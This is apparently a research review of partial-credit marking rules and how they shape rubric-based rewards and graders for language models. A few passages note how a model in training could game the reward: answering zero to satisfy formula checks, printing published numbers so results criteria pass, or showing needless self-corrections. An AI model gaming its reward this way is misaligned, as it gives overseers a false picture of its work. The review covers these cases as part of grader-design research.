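However, some examiners would give this candidate 6 of 6, because many schemes accept a right answer without working. The Scottish Qualifications Authority's *Physics* marking principles give all three marks for "5.0 Ω" without working, because the right answer implies the right formula and substitution, but no marks for a wrong answer of "4.0 Ω" without working.

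AQA also usually gives full marks for a bare right answer in A-level physics, unless the question asks for working or incorrect physics could produce the right number. In the block question, for example, friction and the net force are both 6 N. A candidate who wrongly multiplies the friction by the distance gets the energy lost to friction, which is also 24 J. A rubric writer can likewise check whether incorrect reasoning could produce the right number before giving points for the number alone. This is less likely with the pH criterion in ProfBench than with the block question.

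When a question states the result, a candidate can also work backwards from it. In "Show that" questions, SQA (2026) normally withholds the last mark from a candidate who reaches the required result after an earlier error.

Examiners also have a rule against listing several answers in the hope that one is right. If an AQA physics question asks for a set number of responses and a candidate gives more, each wrong response cancels a right one. Under this rule, a model that named five diseases when asked for one would earn nothing, even if one of them was right.

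### When follow-through stops

Follow-through is too generous if the mistake removes the difficulty from the rest of the question. If a candidate copied the 12 N force as 6 N, it would balance the friction. The acceleration, speed and energy would all be zero, and the candidate could write down the last two without calculation. The IB tells examiners to use their discretion and give fewer follow-through marks when an error makes a question much simpler. AQA gives method marks after one misread because the misread "has not made the question any easier".

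Examiners can also stop giving credit when an earlier mistake leads to an impossible value. The IB's *Further mathematics paper 2 SL markscheme* gives a sine of 1.5 as an example, and its *Mathematics paper 1 TZ2 SL markscheme* gives a probability above 1. In the block problem, a candidate who subtracts the forces in the wrong order gets an acceleration of −2.0 m/s². The square of the speed is then −16, which is impossible for a real speed. If the candidate drops the minus sign without explanation, the speed and energy come out as 4.0 m/s and 24 J, which are both correct. An examiner who compared only the numbers would give both accuracy marks. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) gave no credit when a language model forced a correct final value out of flawed steps like these.

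The hardest cases are errors of principle, where the candidate misunderstands the physics. OCR's *H557/01 Mark Scheme* (2021) gives examiners separate symbols for a transcription error, a power of 10 error and wrong physics. If a candidate ignores friction and finds 4.0 m/s², 5.7 m/s and 48 J, one examiner might take off the two marks for acceleration but give the other four of the six marks because the later answers follow from the candidate's acceleration. Another might decide that the candidate has missed the main point of the question and give much less.

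Examiners sometimes give marks for later steps that build on a wrong equation. In one AQA question about a falling ball, students with an incorrect equation can still earn the next two marks, for choosing what to plot and explaining how the gradient gives the acceleration due to gravity. The equation only has to contain the right variable in the right term.

### How language models apply the rule

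Donaldson and colleagues at University College London tested whether language models could grade handwritten physics solutions. They wrote some perfect solutions and others containing common misconceptions. Most models graded the perfect solutions almost exactly as a human did, but all of them made larger errors on the imperfect ones and tended to be slightly too generous.

In one solution, the student used 0.16 m instead of 0.15 m for the distance between two charged plates. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a minor numerical error and gave 4 of 5 marks, with credit for the error carried forward. The human marker gave 1 of 5, judging that the wrong distance invalidated both the electric field and the acceleration calculated from it.

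The example does not clearly show that the model was wrong. Under AQA's A-level physics rule, a student who copies a number wrongly from the question normally loses one mark, so 4 out of 5 would be a reasonable total. Donaldson and colleagues also note that another human marker might have used different criteria. The disagreement may therefore come as much from the lack of a clear rule as from the model's marking.

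The models didn't have this trouble when the mistake was a missing step. One student correctly found the energy and momentum of some particles in one frame of reference but never converted them to another, which left no faulty working to interpret. Every model gave 7 of 13 marks, split the same way across the parts.

The researchers also had models grade ChatGPT-4o's typed solutions to 18 questions. For each model, they fitted a straight line relating its marks to the human marks. The last column below uses these lines to estimate the mark each model would give an answer that humans scored at 20%.

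| Grading model | Mean error (percentage points) | Estimated mark for a 20% answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-o1 | 19.1 | 90% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 19.1 | 83% |
| ChatGPT-o3-mini-high | 11.3 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 32% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 9.2 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 7.6 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.5 | 21% |

The first three models graded three solutions at a time, while the others graded them one at a time, so part of the improvement may come from the change in procedure. The newer models could also be too harsh. On two questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave marks about 31 points below the human marks. An average error can hide such cases, which matter here because error carried forward applies only to partly wrong answers.

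*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026) studies a question where early mistakes affect later parts. A stone leaves the roof of a 40 m library at 20 m/s, 30° above the horizontal. Students calculate when it lands, how fast it is moving when it does, and whether it falls in a pool that starts 50 m away. The correct time is about 4.1 seconds, and the stone lands about 70 m away, in the pool. A student who forgets the stone's upward speed gets 2.9 seconds and 49.5 m, and would correctly conclude from those numbers that it falls just short of the pool. An examiner has to decide whether that conclusion deserves credit.

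Four instructors and GPT-4o scored 20 students' answers, ten with a general rubric and ten with a detailed checklist. The checklist gave points for particular steps and results in each part. For mid-level answers, the intraclass correlation among the instructors, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.28 with the general rubric and 0.89 with the checklist. The two sets contained different students, and the general-rubric set had only three mid-level answers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

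When GPT-4o graded mid-level answers with the checklist alone, agreement among the instructors and GPT-4o was 0.77 to 0.90. When the prompt also included a fully correct answer and its scores, agreement fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. The instructors gave one student an average of 14.5 out of 20, while GPT-4o's average was 9.3 to 13.0 without the example and 3.0 to 6.0 with it. Tang and colleagues suggest that the example made the model less sensitive to partial credit. They recommend showing examples at several levels of performance, which could include one with an error carried forward.

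Reference solutions can mislead a judge too. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models grade 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. Official solutions made the marks more accurate and deliberately false ones made them less accurate, because the models followed whatever solution they were given. Such a judge might also reject 36 J in the block problem because the reference gives 24 J, without checking whether 36 J follows from the candidate's acceleration. But the study did not test this directly, and most of these questions were worth only one or two marks, which leaves little room for an earlier mistake to carry forward.

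### What the rule costs

To give credit for an error carried forward, an examiner has to redo the calculation with the student's wrong number. Boards sometimes do this in advance. In one AQA question, students count the flashes of a light, at 31 per second, while a ball falls. They then calculate the ball's initial vertical speed. The expected count is 17, but the scheme also allows 16 and 18, and it lists the speeds that follow from each count with different rounding:

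| Flashes | Accepted speeds (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.44 or 0.48 |
| 17 | 0.13, 0.14 or 0.15 |
| 18 | −0.17 or −0.18 |

That makes seven acceptable values for one mark. The examiners can list them all because they allow only three counts, but a student who forgets a term or misreads a graph could get almost any number. For another question, the scheme instead gives a formula, the student's own current multiplied by 9.58 V. A student who finds 1.87 A instead of 1.77 A can still earn the mark for power with 17.9 W, although the right value is 17.0 W.

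The extra work is a reason to limit how often the rule applies. AQA's *Mark scheme* (2021) for GCSE physics says that students should lose marks for an error only once, but that question papers should let students carry forward as few errors as possible. Question writers can do this by supplying a new value for a later part, but the question then no longer tests whether students can connect the steps.

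A rubric for AI answers can use a formula in the same way. A criterion could require the energy to equal 1.5 times the square of the speed in the answer, instead of "gives the energy as 24 J". A program could check this after extracting the two numbers. The rubric would still need a separate criterion for the right value, because any speed can satisfy the formula.

During training, a model that often fails to find the right acceleration could learn to answer zero, because a speed and an energy of zero would then satisfy every later formula. Examiners rarely face this problem. The IB's exception for errors that make a question simpler would prevent it, but someone has to write that exception into the rubric or trust the judge to apply it.

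Deciding which errors are fundamental is harder, and depends partly on what the score is for. An examiner who wants to know whether a student understands mechanics can reasonably ignore most of the effects of a copying error. A nurse who asks a model for a drug dose needs the right number. If the model uses the wrong body weight but does everything else correctly, its answer may deserve 5 of 6 marks as a test of arithmetic, but the patient still gets the wrong dose.

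## How can one criterion be made to depend on another?

Follow-through marks keep an earlier mistake from lowering the score for a student's later work. When the final result has to be right, as with a drug dose, a rubric may need the opposite rule, called a gate. When an earlier criterion isn't met, a hard gate removes all the later points, while a soft gate reduces them.

### Points without their condition

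Suppose a patient has leg cramps and a potassium level of 3.9 mmol/L, which is normal. One criterion requires an answer to explain that the level is normal, and another requires it to conclude that low potassium is probably not the main cause. A model writes, "Your potassium is low, but that is probably not the main cause of your cramps." The judge correctly fails the answer on the first criterion and passes it on the second, so the answer earns points for a conclusion based on a misread test result.

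*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* uses the term "false credit propagation" for this fault, in which a criterion adds or removes points even though the condition that justifies them is absent. More accurate verdicts would not help, because both verdicts on the potassium answer are already correct. The error comes from adding them up as if they were unrelated.

The paper distinguishes two ways one criterion can depend on another. A prerequisite must be met before a later criterion can earn credit. For example, an answer deserves points for using evidence only if the evidence is accurate. An activation condition determines whether a criterion applies. For example, a penalty for omitting a caveat about medical uncertainty makes sense only if the answer gave medical advice. Without that condition, an answer that sensibly gave no medical advice could lose points for the missing caveat.

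### How GEAR discounts a criterion

The paper's method, GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards), dates from June 2026 and has five steps:

1. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into core requirements, extras, penalties and conditions. It then labels plausible pairs as independent or as linked by a weak prerequisite, a strong prerequisite or an activation condition.
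2. A program removes invalid links and breaks any loops, which leaves a graph that runs from earlier criteria to later ones.
3. During training, a judge estimates the probability that the answer meets each criterion.
4. GEAR works through the graph in order and lowers the probability of each criterion whose prerequisites look doubtful.
5. It calculates the usual rubric score, with the adjusted probabilities in place of yes-or-no verdicts.

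A model builds the graph from the question and the rubric, without any answers, so the same links apply to every answer to that question. HealthBench rubrics average 11.48 criteria and 10.92 links.

Each link has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of the later criterion's credit that survives when the earlier one certainly fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition. If $p_i$ is the judge's probability for criterion $i$, and $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of criteria it directly depends on, the adjusted probability is

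$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \bigl(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

A criterion that depends on nothing keeps the judge's probability. Suppose the judge gives the explanation of the potassium level 0.1 and the conclusion 0.9. The conclusion's credit then depends on the type of link:

| Link | Retention factor | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) | 0.576 |
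| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) | 0.252 |
| Activation condition | 0 | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |

The paper's instructions for building graphs use this pair as an example of a strong prerequisite. If the explanation has a weight of 3 and the conclusion a weight of 5, the score falls from (0.3 + 4.5)/8 = 0.60 under the plain sum to (0.3 + 1.26)/8 = 0.20.

When a criterion has several prerequisites, the formula multiplies their factors as if they were independent. This approximation hardly changes the reward. Across the three benchmarks in the paper, the approximate and exact rewards correlated at 0.997 or higher.

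### What happened in training

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three rewards that differed only in how they combined the judge's verdicts. The tests covered medical conversations, long-form writing and legal case analysis (PLawBench). Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 |
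| Hard gates | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave almost the same pattern, with averages of 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9.

The gain depends on having the right links. When the researchers kept the number and types of links but attached them to random criteria, Qwen's average fell to 65.6, slightly below its average with the plain sum. With the right links but a single retention factor for all of them, the average was 70.0.

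A designer can get about half the benefit without a graph. The researchers wrote each condition into the text of the criterion that depended on it and then used a plain sum. In the potassium example, the second criterion would give credit for the conclusion only if the answer had also explained that the level was normal. This rewriting raised the average score across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. It may fall short of GEAR because the judge has to check two things in one verdict, and judges sometimes accept a compound criterion when only part of it is met.

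### Why hard gates suffer when judges err

A hard gate treats an uncertain verdict as a firm one. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that an answer meets a later criterion, and the cut-off for its prerequisite is 0.5. If the judge gives the prerequisite 0.55, the later criterion keeps its full credit of 0.9, but at 0.45 the credit falls to 0. With GEAR's strong link, the same change lowers the credit only from 0.58 to 0.50. In reinforcement learning with a hard gate, a small difference in the judge's confidence could therefore determine which of two equally good answers the model learns from.

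A judge's mistakes also accumulate along a chain of criteria. Suppose an answer meets three criteria, each a prerequisite for the next, and the judge wrongly fails 10% of met criteria at random. Under a plain sum, the last criterion gets credit 90% of the time. Under hard gates, it gets credit only when all three verdicts are right, which happens 73% of the time (0.9³). GEAR would give it an average credit of 0.78 with strong links and 0.85 with weak ones.

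Another experiment suggests that the firm cut-off causes much of the harm. The researchers raised every retention factor to the fourth power, which lowers 0.6 to 0.13 and 0.2 to 0.002. These gates still use the judge's probabilities, but they remove nearly all the credit when a prerequisite clearly fails, except across weak links, which let some through. Qwen averaged 68.0 with them, four points more than with hard gates and above the plain sum.

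The researchers also had people label 300 cases by whether the later criterion deserved its credit. Where it did, GEAR kept 64.8% of the credit, so it removed about a third of what was deserved, while hard gates kept only 23.1%. In a larger check that used the judge's scores instead of human labels, GEAR kept only 27% of the credit even where the judge scored both criteria as met. One likely reason is that the later criterion can still lose credit through another prerequisite, or through one further back in the chain.

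### A soft gate for judging images

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SVGFaith*, use a similar discount to measure whether a computer-generated drawing matches its description. A language model splits the description into yes-or-no requirements, such as "an apple is present" and "the apple is red", and records that the second presupposes the first. A vision model then gives each requirement a score $q_i$ between 0 and 1, and the metric adjusts it:

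$$g_i = q_i \prod_{j \in \text{Anc}(i)} \frac{1+q_j}{2}$$

Here $\text{Anc}(i)$ contains every requirement that $i$ presupposes, directly or indirectly. If the vision model scores the apple 0.1 and the redness 0.9, the redness counts for 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.50. For a single link, this equals GEAR's formula with a retention factor of 0.5. In longer chains, Liang and colleagues apply a discount for each earlier requirement based on its original score, whereas GEAR uses only the adjusted scores of direct prerequisites.

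The metric matched people's judgments of which drawing was more faithful on 88.0% of 1,327 pairs. Asking the same vision model one question about the whole description matched them on 85.0%. Splitting up the description therefore helps, but Liang and colleagues did not test the metric without its gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown. They also haven't used the metric for training, where a drawing model could learn to exploit it.

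The metric averages every requirement, even those that a missing object makes meaningless. Liang and colleagues point out that dropping these would mean scoring each drawing on a different set of requirements, which would make scores harder to compare. GEAR has a related problem with activation conditions, because its denominator includes criteria that do not apply. If 2 of 10 points reward a caveat that matters only when the answer recommends a drug, an answer that rightly recommends none can score at most 0.8. PhysClosureBench avoids this by awarding the points for conditional checks that do not apply.

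### A hierarchy with one gate

A rubric can have a tree structure without any of its criteria depending on each other. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, and wrote each rubric with one of the original paper's authors. Each tree starts with the replication as a whole, branches into the paper's main contributions, and ends in pass-or-fail criteria, of which there are 8,316 across the 20 papers. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

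Averaging averages produces a weighted sum, so each criterion adds to the score regardless of the others. If a contribution carries 40% of the score and is divided into four equal criteria, each is always worth 10%. An agent can therefore earn points for running an experiment with the wrong method. Starace and colleagues want to give some of this partial credit, because correct code that never ran is still progress towards a result.

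The tree does prevent a long list of minor criteria from dominating the score. One rubric has 1,963 criteria, of which 1,815 check that particular runs took place and only 22 check whether the results match the paper. If every criterion counted equally, those 22 would make up about 1% of the score. In a tree, the designer can give them a larger share, no matter how many runs the rubric lists.

PaperBench has one hard gate. Each agent must supply a script that reruns its experiments on a fresh machine, or it gets zero for every run and every result. A program can check that the file exists, so this gate avoids the judge errors that hurt the hard gates in training.

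The evidence shown to the judge can create a looser form of dependence. For a criterion about results, the judge looks at the output of the fresh run and not at the source code. An agent can't pass by pasting in numbers beforehand, but a program that wrote out the published numbers during the run might pass, and would fail only the criteria about the code. Starace and colleagues placed each criterion after the ones it depends on, but did not record the dependencies. They suggest dependency graphs as future work, and GEAR provides them.

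### Why did grouped criteria do better than hard gates?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that giving credit for a group of criteria only when all of them were met worked better than a plain sum, but hard gates did worse in the GEAR experiments. The table compares the medical experiments behind these results, with scores for Qwen2.5-7B on the left and Qwen3-4B on the right.

| | Hard gates | Grouped criteria |
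|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 4,500 from HealthBench | Medical questions from RubricHub |
| What the judge decides | Each criterion separately | Each group as a whole |
| What a failed criterion costs | Its own points and those of criteria that depend on it | The points of its whole group |
| Test | 500 other HealthBench questions with their own rubrics | Physicians' criteria kept out of training |
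| Score with the plain sum | 56.7 | 26.0 |
| Score with the strict rule | 54.6 | 34.9 |

The choice of model is an unlikely explanation. All the models are small, and the result for hard gates also held for Llama-3.1-8B, as did the result for groups for Qwen3-8B.

The tests differ more, since GEAR and its rivals were trained and tested on the same kind of criteria, though on different questions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the same Qwen model, trained with a plain sum on RubricHub, reached at most 31.9 on HealthBench. In the GEAR experiments, which used the same grader, GPT-4.1, the Qwen and Llama models trained with a plain sum averaged 55.2. Other settings differed too, but much of the gap probably comes from training on HealthBench's own rubrics.

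A test of this kind can't show whether a model has become worse at what its rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that harm only by using separate criteria. GEAR's other evaluations can't show it either. The evaluation with the official graders used a different judge but the same kind of criteria. In a blind test, people preferred GEAR's answers to the plain sum's in 72.9% of the pairs where they had a preference, but they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the answers were medically or legally correct.

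The tests do not fully explain the difference in results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also measured coverage with HealthBench's question-specific rubrics, which is closer to the GEAR test. Grouping raised coverage by 1.7 points, while hard gates lowered the HealthBench score by 2.1, though both changes are small.

The structure of the reward may account for this. With hard gates, the judge decides on each criterion separately, and a formula then lets one mistaken "no" cancel other, correct verdicts. With groups, the judge reads all the criteria in a group together and returns one verdict, so there are no separate verdicts within the group for a mistake to cancel. The judge may also overlook a trivial omission when it judges the group as a whole. Nobody has tested this explanation by using both methods with the same model, questions and judge.

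In both papers, tying criteria together without requiring perfection worked better than a plain sum. Partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and soft gates worked better than hard ones. Groups are easier to build than graphs because nobody has to decide which criterion depends on which. But only a graph can let a wrong diagnosis affect credit for the treatment without letting a missing reminder affect credit for either.

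### When a gate removes the wrong points

The model that builds the graph can link the wrong criteria. Two people checked 180 of GEAR's links and found 91.7% of them valid. Of the valid links, 87.3% had the right type, so about one link in five was invalid or had the wrong type. Mistaking a weak prerequisite for a strong one would cut the potassium conclusion's credit from 0.576 to 0.252. The check covered only links in the graphs, so it could not measure how many were missing.

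An example in the paper's own instructions for building graphs makes the criterion "mentions the patient is pregnant" an activation condition for a penalty on recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. This could reward an answer for overlooking the pregnancy. Suppose the criterion is worth 2 points and the penalty is 5. An answer that notes the pregnancy and still recommends the drug scores −3. One that overlooks the pregnancy and recommends the drug scores 0, because the penalty applies only when the answer mentions the pregnancy. The penalty should instead depend on whether the patient is pregnant.

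A gate can also reduce the score of a valid solution that skips a step. In the earlier problem about a block on a level floor, the expected solution finds the acceleration, then the speed, then the kinetic energy. Multiplying the net force of 6 N by the distance of 4 m gives the same 24 J in one line. If the rubric makes the acceleration a strong prerequisite for the energy, this answer gets only a fifth of the energy credit, and under a hard gate it gets none.

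GEAR cannot express that either of two solution routes is acceptable. The researchers tried a version in which only a criterion's strongest prerequisite determined its discount, which treats all its prerequisites as alternatives. Qwen's average fell from 72.6 to 68.8, presumably because most prerequisites are not alternatives. A rubric writer can avoid the problem by broadening the prerequisite, for example to "uses the net force in a valid method", or by omitting the link when several routes are possible.

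The judge can also be wrong about an early step that many others depend on. Suppose an answer gets four steps right, each a strong prerequisite for the next, but the judge gives the first step only 0.1. The hard gate in this table then fails the three later steps too.

| Step | Plain sum | GEAR | SVGFaith's formula | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
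| 3 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2.80** | **1.15** | **1.51** | **0.10** |

GEAR's discount fades with distance from the mistake, while SVGFaith's persists. One bad verdict still removes more than half of the credit under GEAR. A designer could ask a stronger judge to check the first step, or average several verdicts on it, because an error there distorts the score more than an error at the end.

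If the first step really is wrong, the same discounts may be what the designer wants. For example, a treatment plan for a disease the patient doesn't have is worth very little, even if each part follows well from the diagnosis.

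## Can a grader check that the reasoning is valid, not just present?

A gate can withhold credit for a conclusion when the evidence for it is missing, but it can't verify that the answer derives the conclusion from that evidence. An answer may state both and connect them badly or not at all. To catch that, a grader has to decide whether each step follows from what comes before it.

### Matching steps and judging steps

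Suppose a problem is to solve $\sqrt{x+6} = x$, and a rubric lists four statements from the reference solution. A model answers: "A square root is never negative. Squaring both sides gives x² = x + 6. The roots of this equation are 3 and −2. The answer is the larger root, so x = 3."

| Statement on the list | In the answer | Does the step hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| A square root is never negative | yes | true, but the answer never uses it |
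| Squaring gives x² = x + 6 | yes | yes |
| The roots are 3 and −2 | yes | yes |
| x = 3 | yes | no, because the reason is wrong |

A grader who matches steps to the list gives 4 out of 4, but one who judges each step rejects the last, which discards −2 because 3 is larger. The right reason to discard −2 is that the square root would have to be negative. The model's rule would give the wrong answer for $\sqrt{x+6} = -x$, where squaring leads to the same two roots but the solution is −2.

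*Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) automates step matching for 864 physics problems. A program turns each sentence of an answer and each reference step into numbers that represent its meaning. It then counts the sentence-step pairs that are similar enough and checks whether they come in the expected order. Another score falls when the answer keeps returning to the same ideas. The method takes little compute because it needs no judge, but the larger-root answer could score well because none of the scores measures whether one sentence follows from another.

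### Right answers from unsound steps

Rewarding a model only for its final answer does nothing to discourage unsound steps. Mang, Chen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base this way in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025, presented at the ACL conference in 2026). They then studied how it reached correct answers on four sets of mathematics problems, and sorted the faults into six types using an automated search and a review by four human annotators.

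| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes the right value after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
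| Outcome irrelevance | Gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

In one Miracle Step, the model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then gives the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

To find out where such answers come from, the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. Lucky guessing is unlikely, because many of the answers are three-digit numbers or algebraic expressions. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized some answers from its training data, but they call the evidence correlational. The comparison probably rests on few problems, since the annotators found only 21 Miracle Steps.

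Stronger models had the same faults less often. On 32 questions that the small model had solved only by unsound reasoning, the annotators found faults in 4 of 29 answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are probably higher than usual, because the researchers chose questions that tend to produce these faults.

### A reward for the whole solution

Mang and colleagues then replaced the final-answer reward with a rubric score for the whole solution. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a 10-point rubric for each training problem. They told it to use criteria that any valid method could satisfy, and to make points depend on explicit links, such as naming the theorem that connects a calculation to the conclusion. They trained a second small model to imitate Gemini's scores, so that they would not need Gemini to grade every answer during training.

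Of the solutions the imitation scored 0, 98.2% were unsound, but so were 17.6% of those it scored 10. A model in training could therefore earn full marks for some unsound solutions.

Training on this score reduced Miracle Steps from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the result rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this increase to longer derivations, which have more steps where a mistake can occur. When the model had 1,024 attempts at each problem in AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the share of problems with at least one sound and correct solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

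Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for imitation and judged which solutions were sound, so the rubric-trained model may have learned to write what Gemini accepts. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Gemini's verdicts matched those of human annotators well (an F1 score of 0.90) and did not favor that model. The model also gave more correct final answers on all four sets, a measure that doesn't depend on judging the reasoning.

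The researchers also argue that the longer answers are not padding, because longer answers were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). This doesn't settle the question, since hard problems can make answers both longer and worse. A better test would be whether length raises the reward.

### Scoring the first error

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, measured how often correct answers rest on poor reasoning. They gave 14 models 150 mathematics problems that require combining several constraints. The models answered correctly in 996 of 2,100 attempts, and 66 of those correct answers (6.6%) had a process score of 3 or less out of 10.

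For each problem, the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, has a short list of essential steps, which an answer may express in other words. It marks every step of the answer as valid or invalid. The process score is

$$\max\left(0,\; 10 \times \frac{\text{valid steps}}{\text{all steps}} - P_{\text{length}} - P_{\text{first error}}\right)$$

The length penalty takes off up to 3 points when an answer has more or fewer steps than the reference. The first-error penalty takes off up to 5 points and is largest when the first step is wrong, because later steps usually build on it.

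Zheng and colleagues call the 66 answers "lucky guesses", which may be too harsh for some of them. If an answer and its reference both have five steps, and only the answer's first step is invalid, the answer gets 8 points for its valid steps and loses 5. That leaves 3, even if the error was harmless. Because of the length penalty, a flawless answer with eight steps would score only 7 if the reference had five.

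The human annotators who tested the automatic score used a different scheme. They gave up to 7 points for covering the reference steps and 3 for the right answer, then took off up to 1 point each for redundancy, an early first error and lack of rigor. The larger-root answer would keep most of its points despite the bad inference, because it covers reference steps and reaches the right answer. It would score about 8.7 with the full deduction for rigor, or 7 if the annotator did not count its last step as covered.

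The judge agreed with the annotators more closely when it didn't have the list of essential steps (weighted kappa 0.608) than when it did (0.436), even though the annotators marked against that list themselves. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the list makes the judge less willing to accept valid approaches that depart from it.

### Grading the model's own derivation

*PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids grading against a fixed list of steps because physics problems often have several valid solutions. The benchmark contains 11,586 Olympiad-level problems. A judge divides the model's derivation into steps and scores each step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if the idea is right but the execution is flawed, and 0 if it is wrong. The process score is the average of the step scores, and three judges score every answer.

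In one problem, the model must find the thickness of a transparent film from a graph of the light it transmits. Adjacent peaks in the graph are $\Delta\nu$ apart in frequency, and the thickness is $d = c/(2n\,\Delta\nu)$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $n$ is the film's refractive index.

| Step by Claude Opus 4.6 | Grade |
|---|---|
| Recognizes interference in a thin film | 1 |
| Derives the frequencies of the peaks | 1 |
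| Derives the spacing between them | 1 |
| Reads the spacing as 10 THz instead of about 2.35 THz | 0 |
| Calculates a thickness of 11.5 micrometers | 0.5 |

The correct thickness is about 50 micrometers, but the average grade is still 0.70 because the three valid steps make up for the misread graph. Judging each step therefore doesn't remove compensation. The last step gets half credit for correct work with the wrong spacing, though an examiner who allowed follow-through from the earlier error might have given it full marks.

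A process score and an answer score can also rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest process score (49.6), while Grok-4.2 had the most correct answers (33.7%, compared with Claude's 28.1%). The step grades are more useful for finding where a model goes wrong. On average, Claude made its first error at about step 2.5, and weaker open models made theirs near step 1.4.

In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set problems that require research-level derivations in theoretical physics, and they give no partial credit within a part of a question. A part earns its point only if the conclusions, the necessary derivations and the conditions are all correct. A correct formula is not enough when the question also asks for its derivation. An answer loses no credit for an error it explicitly corrects, but a part earns no point if a required argument contains an unresolved contradiction.

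On 63 problems based on published results, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88% of the parts on average but only 68% of the problems completely. Of its 31 failed parts, 20 were incomplete or unsupported, a category that includes results stated without the requested derivation. A grader who looked only for the right formula could have given credit for some of them.

Forgiving a corrected error makes sense because models often abandon a failed idea and start again, and the reader can rely on the corrected argument. Mang and colleagues gave Gemini a similar instruction, with "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2" as an example of something that isn't an error. Forgiving corrected errors requires more care in a training reward, since a model may learn to display corrections it doesn't need.

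### A separate reward for each step

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, found this habit in a model trained with Gunjal and colleagues' method, which gives each whole answer one rubric score. On AIME 2025, another set of 30 competition problems, the model averaged 25 self-correction phrases per answer, up from about one before training.

A single score also gives a solution's good and bad steps the same credit. A judge checked 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B step by step and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with the right answer were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with the wrong answer were right.

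The researchers' method, SRaR, gives each step its own reward. The judge reports which rubric items apply to an answer and which step each item concerns. Items for expected steps and useful extras add points, and items for known pitfalls subtract them. For every word in step $k$, the training signal is

$$\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{d_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the whole answer, mostly for a correct result, and $d_k$ is the sum of the rubric points for step $k$. Each is normalized using its mean and standard deviation over the model's attempts at the same problem. If a correct result contributes +0.8 and a bad second step contributes −1.5, the total for that step is −0.7, so training makes the step less likely even though the answer was right.

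On six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy was 72.5% with SRaR and 69.0% with the single rubric score. On AIME 2025, 14 of 30 solutions had a correct answer and no invalid step with SRaR, compared with 10 of 29 with the single score, but these samples are too small to show much. In a larger sample of 960 answers per model, 26.5% of answers repeated themselves in loops with SRaR and 48.1% with the single score. The rate was 56.8% before training, so the single score seems to have encouraged self-correction rather than looping in general.

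SRaR compares the third step of one attempt with the third step of another, even if the attempts take different routes. An item such as "mentions the discriminant" still tests only for presence, even when the judge links it to a step.

### How well do judges find invalid steps?

All these methods depend on a judge that can detect when a step doesn't follow. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares several step verifiers, models that score a solution one step at a time.

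| Verifier | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
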